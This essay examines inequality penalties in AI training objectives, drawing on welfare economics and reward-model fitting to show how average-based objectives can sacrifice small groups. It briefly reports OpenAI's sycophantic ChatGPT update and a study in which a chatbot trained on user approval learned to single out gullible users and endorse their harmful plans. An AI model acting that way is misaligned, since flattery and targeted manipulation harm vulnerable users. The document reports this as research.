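# Penalising inequality between stakeholders in the objectives of AI systems

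## How an AI objective can sacrifice a subgroup

Designers usually train an AI system to raise one number, an average or total over many people or cases, and that number can rise while a small group becomes much worse off. An inequality penalty lowers the score in training when the people the system affects fare unequally. Welfare economists debated the trade-off between raising the total or average and sharing it equally long before machine learning. In machine learning, someone has to choose a formula for training, and that formula may not protect anyone.

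### Where the objective comes from

*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) describes the main branches of machine learning by what each one optimises, which is nearly always an average. When a system learns to predict whether borrowers will repay, each wrong prediction on a past case incurs a penalty, called the loss, and training searches for the prediction rule with the smallest average loss. When a system takes actions and receives rewards, training searches for the policy (the rule for choosing an action in each situation) that brings in the most reward over time. Often each reward comes from a different person. In a clinical trial that assigns treatments to one patient after another, with survival as the reward, the average reward over time is also an average over patients.

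*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the general objective for tasks with many steps, which is to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the task is a maths problem, a program can check the answer and supply the reward. Much of what chatbots do can't be checked this way, so developers build a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The standard method for fitting the reward model assumes that they pick answer i over answer j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two answers' scores, and adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 5 to all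 of them changes nothing. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on average over a large set of prompts.

This objective usually contains a penalty already. Developers subtract β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point, which stops it from chasing the reward model's errors too far. An inequality penalty would have the same shape:

average utility − λ × inequality

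Here utility is a number for how well a person fares, and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the objective falls for each unit of measured inequality. Developers also add several rewards together, and the proportions matter. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of ChatGPT, and that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, although it had done well on aggregate measures in an earlier trial with real users.

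### Ninety people and ten

Suppose a system affects 100 people, 90 in group A and 10 in group B, and its designers can choose between three policies.

| Policy | Utility of each person in A | Utility of each person in B | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 910 | 9.1 |
| Q | 9 | 7 | 880 | 8.8 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 600 | 6.0 |

Maximising the average means choosing P over Q. Going from Q to P gives 90 people one extra unit each and takes six units from each of ten people, for a total gain of 90 and a total loss of 60. This is a subgroup sacrifice, meaning a choice that makes an identifiable group much worse off because doing so raises the aggregate score. Comparing these totals requires the strong assumption that a 7 means the same thing in both groups.

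The average gives each member of group B the same weight as a member of A, but B is small, so its losses have little effect. The utility of B's members under P could fall from 1 to −1 and P would still have the higher average, 8.9 to 8.8. With the original utilities, Q has the higher average only if B's share of the population exceeds one in seven. If B made up 15 of the 100, for example, Q would lead by 8.70 to 8.65. The averages for P and Q differ by only about 3 per cent, yet a member of B has seven times the utility under Q. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) makes a similar point about prediction, that a small aggregate loss can hide a larger change in who bears the errors.

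The same weighting operates at every step of training. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic marking of school science answers and wrote the average loss as a sum of group losses, each multiplied by the group's share of the data. The same shares weight each group's contribution to the gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the model. In the paper's data from a Californian state test, top-scoring answers by English learners were under 1 per cent of all responses, so they had almost no influence on the model. Across five exam questions, the trained marker widened the gap between the two groups' chances of a top score by about 3.4 to 9.0 per cent, relative to the gap in the human marks, while its overall accuracy stayed between roughly 89 and 94 per cent.

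The effect is modest, between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues deliberately trained on 1 per cent of the available answers to imitate questions with little data. The mechanism also differs a little from the choice of P. The English learners can lose without anyone else gaining, because training gave the marker very little reward for learning what a good answer from them looks like.

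### Counting heads instead of losses

A reward model fitted to comparisons can treat a minority worse than an average of utilities would. Let the 100 people compare P with Q, and let each pick the policy under which they fare better. Ninety pick P. The fit sets the gap between the two scores at about 2.2, the value at which P wins nine times in ten, and it would set the same gap if members of B stood to lose sixty units instead of six. Annotators report which option they prefer and never by how much. (Real annotators waver, and their wavering leaks some information about how strongly they feel.)

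If B makes up 40 of the 100 people, Q has the higher average utility, 8.2 against 6.4, but sixty people still pick P, so the reward model favours P too. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an everyday example in which 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers, 40 per cent want careful caveats, and a model trained on the averaged preferences favours directness. *PAFO* (2026) describes the same bias towards the majority in reward models trained on pooled data, and fits separate reward models to groups to correct it.

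*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the scores that fit best rank the options by Borda count rather than strictly by majority rule. In a Borda count, an option earns a point for every rival that a voter places below it. If the same sixty and forty people compare all three policies, Q beats P by 140 points to 120, because members of B put even R above P. Including an option that nobody ranks first can therefore determine whether the minority loses out.

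### Welfare functions and constraints

A welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number for how good the outcome is. Kasy writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), with one V for each person, and writes the effect of a small policy change as dF = Σ ωᵢ dVᵢ. This is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, each multiplied by a weight ωᵢ for how much that person's welfare counts. A plain average gives everybody the same weight. In the example, Q scores higher than P when each member of B has more than one and a half times the weight of a member of A.

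Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that ordinary accuracy is a welfare function too. A designer who maximises the share of correct predictions is maximising an unweighted average of people's benefits, and so takes a position on how benefits should be distributed, perhaps without noticing. This seems right if, as they explicitly assume, what people get from the system is a correct prediction about themselves. That assumption fits medical diagnosis well but lending less well, since an applicant who is going to default may be very happy for the bank to predict repayment. In such cases accuracy doesn't measure anyone's welfare, and a designer who wants to compare stakeholders (the people or groups whose welfare the system affects) has to measure something else.

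Rosenfeld and Xu also give a constrained objective, in which the system maximises expected utility while its actions stay within an allowed set. They have scarce jobs and loan funds in mind, but a minimum level of utility for each person has the same form. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any term in an objective, including an inequality penalty, whereas a constraint removes options before the maximising starts. If nobody may fall below 5, P is ruled out whatever its average, so the system takes Q. If exact equality is required, only R is left.

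### Three axioms

Economists test welfare functions against axioms, conditions that a sensible ranking of outcomes should meet. These three come up constantly:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which utility. If Ann has 10 and Ben has 1, that is exactly as good as Ann having 1 and Ben 10.
- The Pareto principle: if some people are better off and nobody is worse off, the outcome is better. Q is better than R, since members of A get 9 instead of 6 and members of B get 7 instead of 6.
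- The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle: moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them narrows and the total stays the same, makes the outcome better (in a weaker version, no worse). Utilities of 9 and 2 are better than 10 and 1.

None of these three axioms settles the choice between P and Q. Moving from P to Q makes members of A worse off, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply. The move also lowers the total by 30, so it isn't a pure transfer. Anonymity only rules out the complaint that the losers are group B in particular; leaving ten members of A at 1 would be just as bad. The plain average satisfies all three if we use the weaker version of the transfer principle, because moving utility from one person to another doesn't change the sum.

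P is also not a mistake that better engineering would fix. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a short proof that any model whose group losses differ from those of the average-loss minimiser, here P, makes at least one group worse off. A model that was at least as good for every group and better for one would have a lower average loss than the minimiser, which is impossible. In this case, departing from P makes the 90 people in A worse off.

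Reward models satisfy the Pareto principle less reliably. For them, it means that if every annotator ranks one answer above another, the fitted scores should too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a proof that the standard fit can fail even this when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers. The result comes from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), which also reports that the failure disappears if the reward can take any form. Large neural networks are far more flexible than a weighted sum, so it's unclear how much this matters in practice.

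R is perfectly equal, so its inequality is zero on any measure. An objective with a heavy enough inequality penalty will therefore rank R above Q, even though everyone does worse under R. Philosophers call this problem levelling down.

### Two questions and four views

People who argue about inequality penalties are often arguing about different questions. One is whether any penalty ranks P, Q and R, and harder cases, in a way that matches what people mean by fairness. The other is whether group B ends up better off when developers train a system on that penalty. Group B may not benefit even if the penalty ranks the cases as people would.

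*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows one way an AI objective can sacrifice a subgroup. The researchers trained a chatbot to earn approval from users simulated by another language model, some of whom came to it with problems as they would to a therapist. In one version, only 2 per cent of the users were gullible enough to reward the chatbot for endorsing harmful plans. The chatbot learned to identify them from cues in their background and encouraged their plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how common such people are. A penalty on inequality computed from the users' feedback would not have corrected the problem, because the vulnerable users gave good feedback and training had no other measure of their utility.

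There are roughly four views about what the objective should be. The first is that, if the utilities are correct, the outcome with the highest total is best, however it is distributed. The second is that inequality is bad in itself and designers should subtract it from the total, multiplied by some weight λ. The third, the priority view, is that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of what anyone else has. Finally, some people would rule out certain losses altogether, so that no gain to group A, however large, could justify them.

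## The view that the total is enough

Utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, so they would choose P over Q. If the numbers measure how well people fare, P does more good. Utilitarians hold that this choice takes group B into account, because a unit of well-being that a member of B loses counts exactly as much as one that a member of A gains. On their view, anyone who chooses Q has to give more weight to B's units than to A's.

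Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds almost no argument in Bentham or Mill for adding up utilities. The economist John Harsanyi gave one in 1955, and people who defend the total, including some who work on language models, still rely on it.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state its three premises:

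- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, the person can compare any two lotteries, never ranks them in a circle, doesn't change their order when the same third prospect is mixed into both, and treats no outcome as infinitely good or bad.
- Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- The Pareto principle holds for lotteries too, and two lotteries that are equally good for everybody are equally good overall.

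Society's ranking therefore has the form W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b, where each U is one person's utility and each a is a positive weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, and we want to know how good it is for Ann to get an apple and Bob a strawberry. With some made-up numbers, the proof runs like this:

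1. Give a banana utility 1 and a coconut 0. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 70 per cent chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut, her utility for an apple is 0.7. Say Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.4.
2. Build society's scale the same way, with 1 for two bananas and 0 for two coconuts. Suppose a banana for one of them and a coconut for the other scores 0.5, whoever gets the banana.
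3. Now give Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. Only Ann's fruit is in question, so by the Pareto principle society follows her preferences, and the outcome scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
4. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good.
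5. Half the score we are looking for therefore equals half of 0.35 + 0.2. The score is 0.55, which is 0.5 × Ann's utility + 0.5 × Bob's.

Someone who believes in inequality penalties should object to step 4. In one toss Ann and Bob do well or badly together, and in the other exactly one of them always gets a coconut they don't want. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first toss, although neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to. They must give up either the Pareto principle for lotteries or, as Peter Diamond did in 1967, the expected utility axioms for society. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) extends the theorem to reward functions, so anyone combining them faces the same choice.

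Mongin and Pivato also stress that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities, as at roulette. If Ann and Bob want different things and also disagree about the odds, as people do at a horse race, in general no social ranking satisfies all the premises. This limit matters for AI systems because people disagree about what those systems will do.

The theorem also does not fix the weights, and enough extra weight on group B makes the sum favour Q. Harsanyi needs equal weights. The natural way to get them is to add anonymity, which requires a common scale for different people's utilities. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive equal weights from further axioms by scaling each person's utility from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best.

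The result then depends heavily on which options set the scale. In an example Peitler and Schlag discuss, four children can each have 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child dies of a curable illness. If the scale covers only those two options, the extra toy is worth one unit to each of the four and the cure is worth one unit to the fifth, so the total favours the toys by four to one. If the scale also covers outcomes in which the other children die, an extra toy is worth almost nothing and the total favours the cure. Peitler and Schlag give axioms for both versions, but only the wider scale gives an acceptable answer.

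### An equal chance of being anyone

In his other argument, Harsanyi imagines a rational observer who is about to become one of the people affected. The observer has an equal chance of becoming each of them, and will take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. In the example, the observer has a 90 per cent chance of being in group A. The expected utility of each policy is therefore its average utility, and the observer chooses P.

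John Rawls used a similar device but reached a different answer, because he didn't let the people choosing use probabilities. He thought they would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best, which here is Q. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) replied that expected utility is the right rule, and that maximin discriminates against the legitimate needs of anybody who is well off, healthy or talented.

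Amartya Sen raised a problem for both of Harsanyi's arguments. Their utilities come from people's choices between gambles, and it isn't obvious that such numbers measure well-being. Suppose the figures for P, Q and R are amounts of well-being, and the observer is cautious enough that the utility of an amount w is √w. P then scores about 2.95 and Q about 2.96, so the observer chooses Q. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the point. They think the theorem ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. Simply adding up well-being is then correct only if a sure amount of well-being is no better than an even chance of doubling it or losing it all, which most people would find hard to believe.

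Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact units before decision theory, so using gambles to define them is legitimate, and the dispute with Sen is "a semantic storm in a teacup". This seems a good defence of calling Harsanyi's conclusion utilitarianism, but it's less help to someone training an AI system on clicks, ratings or correct predictions. Those numbers didn't come from gambles, and neither theorem gives a reason to add up the numbers themselves rather than, say, their square roots.

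Some evidence also suggests that people don't treat the two questions as one. The questionnaire study *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) asked respondents to rank distributions of money, presented either as risks or as incomes of different people, and found that the rankings differed systematically. Harsanyi could reply that the respondents were inconsistent.

### Diminishing marginal utility

Utilitarians have a more practical reason for thinking that an inequality penalty is unnecessary. Money has diminishing marginal utility, so an extra dollar does less for people the more they already have. If utility rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling adds the same amount, moving $1,000 from someone earning $100,000 to someone earning $10,000 lowers the richer person's utility by about 0.010 units and raises the poorer person's by about 0.095. Maximising total utility therefore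 favours the transfer even without an inequality penalty.

On this view, a penalty on unequal utility counts poorer people's greater need for money twice. If one person has $10,000 and another has $40,000, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to the poorer person. A system maximising average utility would therefore take up to $4 from the richer person to give the poorer person $1, even if administration used up the other $3. Subtracting 0.25 times the gap between their utilities from that average gives the poorer person's utility three times the weight of the richer person's, so the system would take up to $12. Utilitarians see no justification for the extra $8, because the utilities already account for the poorer person's greater need.

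The argument depends on the score measuring utility. A sum of dollars or correct predictions doesn't account for need, and a penalty may be a crude way to do so. A penalty also isn't double counting if the designer thinks inequality between lives is bad in itself, apart from the poor person's need for money, because utilitarians give no weight to inequality itself.

The total does need less information than an inequality penalty. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that a sum requires comparing people's gains and losses but not their levels. To choose between P and Q, a utilitarian has to know that A's members gain one unit each and B's lose six. An inequality penalty also requires knowing that B's members end up below A's, which is often harder to establish.

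### A thousand people at 45

The standard objection is that a sum can favour very unequal outcomes even when the units are right. In *The Equality Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook sympathetic to utilitarianism, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) compare an outcome in which 1,000 people all have well-being of 45 with one in which 500 have 80 and 500 have 20. The totals are 45,000 and 50,000, so utilitarians must prefer the unequal outcome, even though half the people have less than half the well-being they would have had in the equal one.

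They offer four replies. First, utilitarians care a great deal about equality in practice, because of diminishing marginal utility and because inequality can cause social conflict. Second, the intuition is unreliable. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that we are used to counting things, not the quality of experiences, so we probably read 80 and 20 as amounts of stuff. To correct for this, MacAskill and colleagues restate the choice in money: everyone gets $13,500, or half get $10,000 and half get $50,000. The unequal option no longer looks so bad. However, $13,500 seems too low. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, the equal option's 45 corresponds to about $19,550. Equality would then nearly double the poorer half's income, so the objection keeps much of its force.

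The strongest reply uses a gamble. Abel and Beth can each have 45 for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. Each expects 50 from the toss, and we may assume that both prefer it. But the result is certain to be unequal, so anyone who rejected inequality among the thousand people has to overrule both Abel and Beth. If the objective is the average minus λ times the gap, the gamble scores 50 − 60λ and the certain option scores 45, so the system rejects the gamble whenever λ is above one twelfth.

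Some philosophers would turn down the gamble. Greaves cites Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who argue that we should decide as we would with full information. We would then know that one person will get 80 and that another, who would much rather have 45, will get 20.

Abel and Beth both have something to gain from the coin, but the members of group B do not, because each of them gets 1 for certain under P.

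### Separate persons

Rawls thought utilitarianism's basic mistake was that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A sensible person goes to the dentist, accepting some pain now to avoid more later, and the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, where one person suffers and another benefits.

Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that nearly everyone accepts some uncompensated losses. Taxing the rich to help the poor imposes such losses, and the philosopher David Brink notes that Rawls's own principles do too. Q also imposes them, since each member of A has one unit less than under P and gets nothing in return. The lack of compensation therefore can't decide between P and Q, because either choice leaves someone uncompensated.

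A related complaint is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers for well-being. According to this complaint, a utilitarian with enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people would feel no more torn than if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell replies that a utilitarian can value each person separately, and so has a reason to regret the loss of one even when saving someone else outweighs it. This answers the complaint about attitudes, but it doesn't change which policy the utilitarian picks.

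Thomas Nagel's version does help to choose between P and Q. He suggested looking at each option from each person's point of view and choosing the one that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. A member of B loses six units under P, while a member of A loses only one under Q, so his rule selects Q, and would still do so if group A had a billion members.

Derek Parfit thought ignoring numbers in this way was a mistake. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of others an extra minute. A year is about half a million minutes. If we made that choice once in favour of each person in a community of just over a million, everyone would gain a year. If we had instead given the minute to everyone else each time, each person would have gained about two years.

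This is a good argument against refusing to add up small benefits when everyone takes a turn at losing the year, but it's a weaker argument for P. A trained system may make the same kind of choice millions of times, but if the losses always fall on group B, repetition only makes B's members worse off. Chappell and Meissner add that the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others, so what is right for the series is right for a single case. But that assumes we can measure the value of the series by its total, which Rawls and Nagel deny.

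### The average as a target for language models

An early forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, used the theorem to argue that a well-designed AI would maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. (CEV is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cited Harsanyi in defending the population's average utility as the goal of preference learning. They concede that the theorem doesn't quite apply, because their utilities are for definite outcomes and his are for lotteries.

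In a paper by Aouad and colleagues, maximising average utility protects a minority. Suppose 70 per cent of users gain 1 unit from an answer and 30 per cent lose 10. Average utility falls by 2.3, so a utilitarian would reject the answer. Standard reward-model training in effect counts how many people prefer each answer, so it favours this one however much the minority loses, even allowing for some randomness in people's choices. Aouad and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the standard method gives the least influence to the people with the strongest preferences.

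Their alternative fits the reward model only to which answer in each pair most people choose, ignoring the size of the majority. They prove that this ranks answers by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that strong feelings on one side balance equally strong feelings on the other. In a test with 200 simulated people, based on interviews with real ones, this method cut disagreement with the true average from about 12 per cent of answer pairs to 8 per cent.

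Symmetry is a strong assumption when the concern is that a subgroup will be sacrificed. The 70/30 example isn't symmetric, and the new method would make the same mistake there as the old one, because most choices still favour the answer. It would also choose P over Q.

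## The view that inequality should be subtracted from the total

Egalitarians, unlike utilitarians, think it matters in itself whether one person has more than another. Temkin's essay *Inequality* (2001), which summarises his 1993 book, gives the example of handing one piece of candy to Andrea and two to Rebecca. Andrea will immediately say that this is unfair because Rebecca got more, even though she may like her own piece.

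Temkin thinks it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. This differs from wanting to help the poor, because people who favour redistribution only to reduce suffering would be just as pleased if the poor gained the same amount and the rich gained even more. Temkin doesn't count maximin as egalitarian in his sense, since it allows any increase in inequality, however large, if the worst-off person gains slightly. Critics often attribute concern about inequality to envy. Temkin replies that someone today can condemn the inequality between an ancient clan leader and his or her servants while living far better than the leader did.

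The words "no fault or choice" make this view hard to write into an objective. Temkin does not think it unfair if parents end up poorer than their children because they freely made sacrifices for them. But a penalty computed from utilities alone is the same however the inequality came about. If the ten members of group B had a utility of 1 because they had turned down a service they understood, the penalty on P would be as large as if the system had neglected them. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which differences to count.

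Temkin also thinks that equality is only one value among several. If two outcomes are both perfectly equal, but everyone is much better off in one of them, that one is clearly better, and the difference can't be due to equality. This is a reason to subtract inequality from average utility instead of simply minimising inequality. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, list several formulas that score inequality alone. On any of them, a policy that gave everybody 1 would score better than Q. Chen and Hooker warn that these formulas may not suit decisions like mortgage lending, where the overall benefit matters too.

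### Whose complaint counts, and how much

Temkin measures inequality by individuals' complaints. Anyone who is worse off than others through no fault of their own has a complaint, whether or not they voice it, and the best-off person has none. Temkin considers three ways to measure the size of a complaint, which compare the person with the best-off person, with the average, or with everyone who is better off. *Gini, Deprivation and Complaints* (Cowell 2006) turns these into formulas. Under P, a member of B is 9 units below the best-off person, 8.1 below the average, and 9 below each of the ninety people who are better off.

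The choice of comparison matters more for people in the middle. Someone with 9.5 under P would have a complaint when compared with the members of A, who have half a unit more, but not when compared with the average, which is below 9.5.

To combine the complaints, Temkin considers adding them up as they are or giving extra weight to the larger ones. He defends adding on the ground that "more of the bad is worse than less of the bad", in a passage of his book quoted in Gustafsson's *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* (2020). If each person is compared with everyone better off, the complaints add up to the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. P has 900 unequal pairs, each with a gap of 9, so its total is 8,100. The total is 1,800 for Q and zero for R.

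*The size of inequality and its badness* (2003) raises two doubts about this. First, a gap's badness may not be proportional to its size, so a single gap of 9 could be worse than three gaps of 3. Second, complaints seem to belong to a theory on which inequality is bad for the person who has the complaint, while Temkin thinks it makes the outcome worse in an impersonal way. The second doubt hardly affects a designer, who needs a number either way, but the first does, because multiplying a measure by λ keeps the penalty proportional to whatever the measure counts.

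### Three penalties

Three measures of inequality are common in objectives of the form average utility − λ × inequality:

- The gap is the difference between the average utilities of the two groups.
- The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
- The Gini term is half the average difference between two people picked at random, where the same person can be picked twice.

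For P, two random people come from different groups with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and when they do, they differ by 9. The average difference is 1.62, and the Gini term is half of that, 0.81.

| Measure | P | Q | R | Q beats P when λ is above | R beats Q when λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.043 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.14 | 4.7 |
| Gini term | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.48 | 15.6 |

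When the penalty uses the gap, P scores 9.1 − 9λ, Q scores 8.8 − 2λ, and R always scores 6. The thresholds are therefore λ = 0.3/7, or about 0.043, where P and Q tie, and λ = 1.4, where Q and R tie. A value of λ can't be interpreted without knowing the measure of inequality. At λ = 2, the system picks R if the penalty uses the gap, and Q if it uses either of the other measures.

With two groups of fixed size, the three measures are proportional to one another. Here the standard deviation is 0.3 times the gap and the Gini term is 0.09 times the gap. These ratios change with the group sizes, and a Gini penalty does less for a smaller group. Suppose B has only one member out of 100. Under P the gap is still 9, but the standard deviation falls to 0.90 and the Gini term to 0.089. The objective now favours Q over P only if λ exceeds 0.13 for the gap, 1.3 for the standard deviation or 13.4 for the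 Gini term.

Whether this is a flaw depends on which pattern of inequality is worst, a question Temkin found surprisingly hard. He compares a world where a few people are badly off and the rest are well off, a world split evenly between the two, and a world where only a few are well off. There are egalitarian reasons to call each of them the worst. In the first, so few people bear the whole burden, which seems especially unfair, as when a bully humiliates a handful of people. The even split is the worst if worlds where nearly everyone is at the same level look close to equal. The third is the worst if we count how many people are worse off than someone else. This is why so many of Temkin's audiences name medieval Europe, with a few nobles living in luxury among a mass of serfs, as a low point.

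The Gini term and the standard deviation are both highest for the even split, and both give P the same score as its mirror image, in which ten people have 10 and ninety have 1. The gap is the same in all three worlds. People who worry about a system sacrificing a subgroup probably have something like the bully in mind, and none of these measures ranks that case as the worst. Temkin thinks at least twelve such considerations affect our judgements about inequality, so a single measure is unlikely to capture them all.

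The gap is not diluted when the group is small, but it has other problems. Someone has to choose the groups, and Chen and Hooker point out that there is no clear principle for doing so, apart from following the law. Temkin adds that what ultimately matters is how individuals fare. He would oppose taking from a badly off member of the richer group to help a well-off member of the poorer one, even though this would reduce the gap. Suppose one member of A had only 2 under Q. Taking a unit from her and giving it to a member of B who has 7 would bring the group averages closer together, but it would also raise both the standard deviation and the Gini term, as it should.

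### Turning the Gini penalty into weights

The Gini term can also be written as a set of weights on people's ranks, which shows when the penalty goes too far. Line up n people from worst off to best off, and call the utility of the person in place k uₖ. This person is above k − 1 others and below n − k. When we add up the gaps between all pairs, uₖ is therefore added k − 1 times and subtracted n − k times. Dividing by n² gives the Gini term:

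Gini term = (1/n²) Σ (2k − n − 1) uₖ

Subtracting λ times this from the average gives

average − λ × Gini term = Σ wₖuₖ, where wₖ = (1/n) × [1 + λ(n + 1 − 2k)/n]

So the objective is a weighted sum in which the worst-off person has the largest weight and each better-off person has a smaller one. In 1981 the economist John Weymark studied the family of such sums, now called generalised Gini welfare functions. The weights cannot be negative, and they cannot increase from one person to the next better-off person. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026) note in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* that equal weights make the sum utilitarian, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person makes it maximin.

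When λ is 1, the weighted sum is the expected utility of the worse off of two people picked at random. Under P, there is a 0.81 probability that both people come from group A and have a utility of 10. Otherwise the worse off is from group B and has a utility of 1. Group B therefore gets 19 per cent of the weight, although it is only 10 per cent of the population. P scores 0.81 × 10 + 0.19 × 1 = 8.29, and Q scores higher, at 8.62.

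### When a penalty punishes gains

The best-off person's weight is (1/n) × [1 − λ(n − 1)/n], which is negative if λ exceeds n/(n − 1), or about 1.01 for 100 people. The objective then falls when the best-off person gains and nobody else is affected, which violates the Pareto principle. At λ = 2, the 25 best-off of the 100 people have negative weights.

For the 100 people in the example, a Gini penalty with λ between 0.48 and 1.01 ranks Q above P and never counts anyone's gain as a loss. These values of λ are far below the 15.6 at which R would win.

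A heavier penalty can block help for the poor themselves. Suppose ten people have 10 and ninety have 1, and a new policy would raise forty of the ninety to 10 and change nothing for the others. The average rises from 1.9 to 5.5, but the Gini term also rises, from 0.81 to 2.25, because the population is now split evenly between 10 and 1. If λ is above 2.5, the system will reject the policy. Temkin noticed this problem for egalitarians and called it dismaying. He says we certainly shouldn't oppose such programmes, since other values can outweigh the extra inequality, which in this example means keeping λ below 2.5.

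The standard deviation does worse on this test. Suppose 99 people have 5 and one has 15. The average is 5.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.995, so with λ = 0.15 the objective is 4.95. If that one person also had 5, the objective would be higher, at 5. Avoiding this in every case requires a λ of no more than 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.10 for 100 people, but choosing Q over P requires a λ of at least 0.14, so no standard-deviation penalty can do both.

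A penalty on the gap can do this, but only for a narrow range of λ. While group A is ahead, a gain for one of its members raises the objective as long as λ is below 0.9. If B might be ahead in some other situation, the limit drops to 0.1, because B's members contribute so little to the average. That leaves values of λ between 0.043 and 0.1.

Gustafsson uses a similar calculation against Temkin's way of adding complaints. In the example, one person in a population of n has 2 units of utility and everyone else has 1. That person's extra unit gives each of the other n − 1 people a complaint of 1. If the objective is total utility minus λ times the sum of the complaints, the extra unit makes things better only when λ is below 1/(n − 1). Since n can be as large as we like, Gustafsson concludes that inequality can have practically no weight.

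His limit is the same as the limit on the Gini penalty in different units, because the Gini term divides the complaints by n² and the average divides the total by n. A designer who knows how many people the system affects can rescale λ, and for 100 people the largest permitted value is enough to reject P, so the penalty is not negligible. But Gustafsson is right that averaging gives up an idea Temkin liked, that each further complaint makes things worse by its full amount.

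The limit restricts how small a group the Gini penalty can protect. Q beats P only if group B has more than a seventh of the total weight. With λ = 1, a worst-off group that makes up a share s of the population has a weight of 2s − s², so B must be more than about 7.4 per cent of the population. That is about half the share it needs under the plain average, but the penalty would still not protect a group of 1 per cent.

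Steeper weights solve this. The objective could be the expected utility of the worst off of sixteen random people, instead of the worse off of two. The worst-off 1 per cent then has about 15 per cent of the weight, which is enough for Q to win. This objective is still a generalised Gini function with all weights positive.

### Does doubling everyone's utility raise inequality?

If everyone's utility under P doubles, members of A have 20 and members of B have 2. The gap doubles from 9 to 18, and the Gini term from 0.81 to 1.62. Both are absolute measures, which rise when all utilities grow in proportion and stay the same when everyone gains an equal amount. Dividing the Gini term by the average utility gives the ordinary Gini coefficient, a relative measure, which for P is 0.089 both before and after the doubling. If everyone gains 10 units instead, the coefficient falls to 0.042. Most familiar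 measures of income inequality, including the Atkinson index, are relative.

Temkin isn't satisfied with either absolute or relative measures of inequality. Being 1,000 units behind someone seems worse for a person who has 1,000 than for a person who has a million, but an absolute measure treats the two cases alike. A relative measure goes too far the other way, treating having 1 when someone else has 10 as just as bad as having 100 when someone else has 1,000. Temkin agrees that a gap of nine units matters more for someone who has 1 than for someone who has 100, but not a hundred times more.

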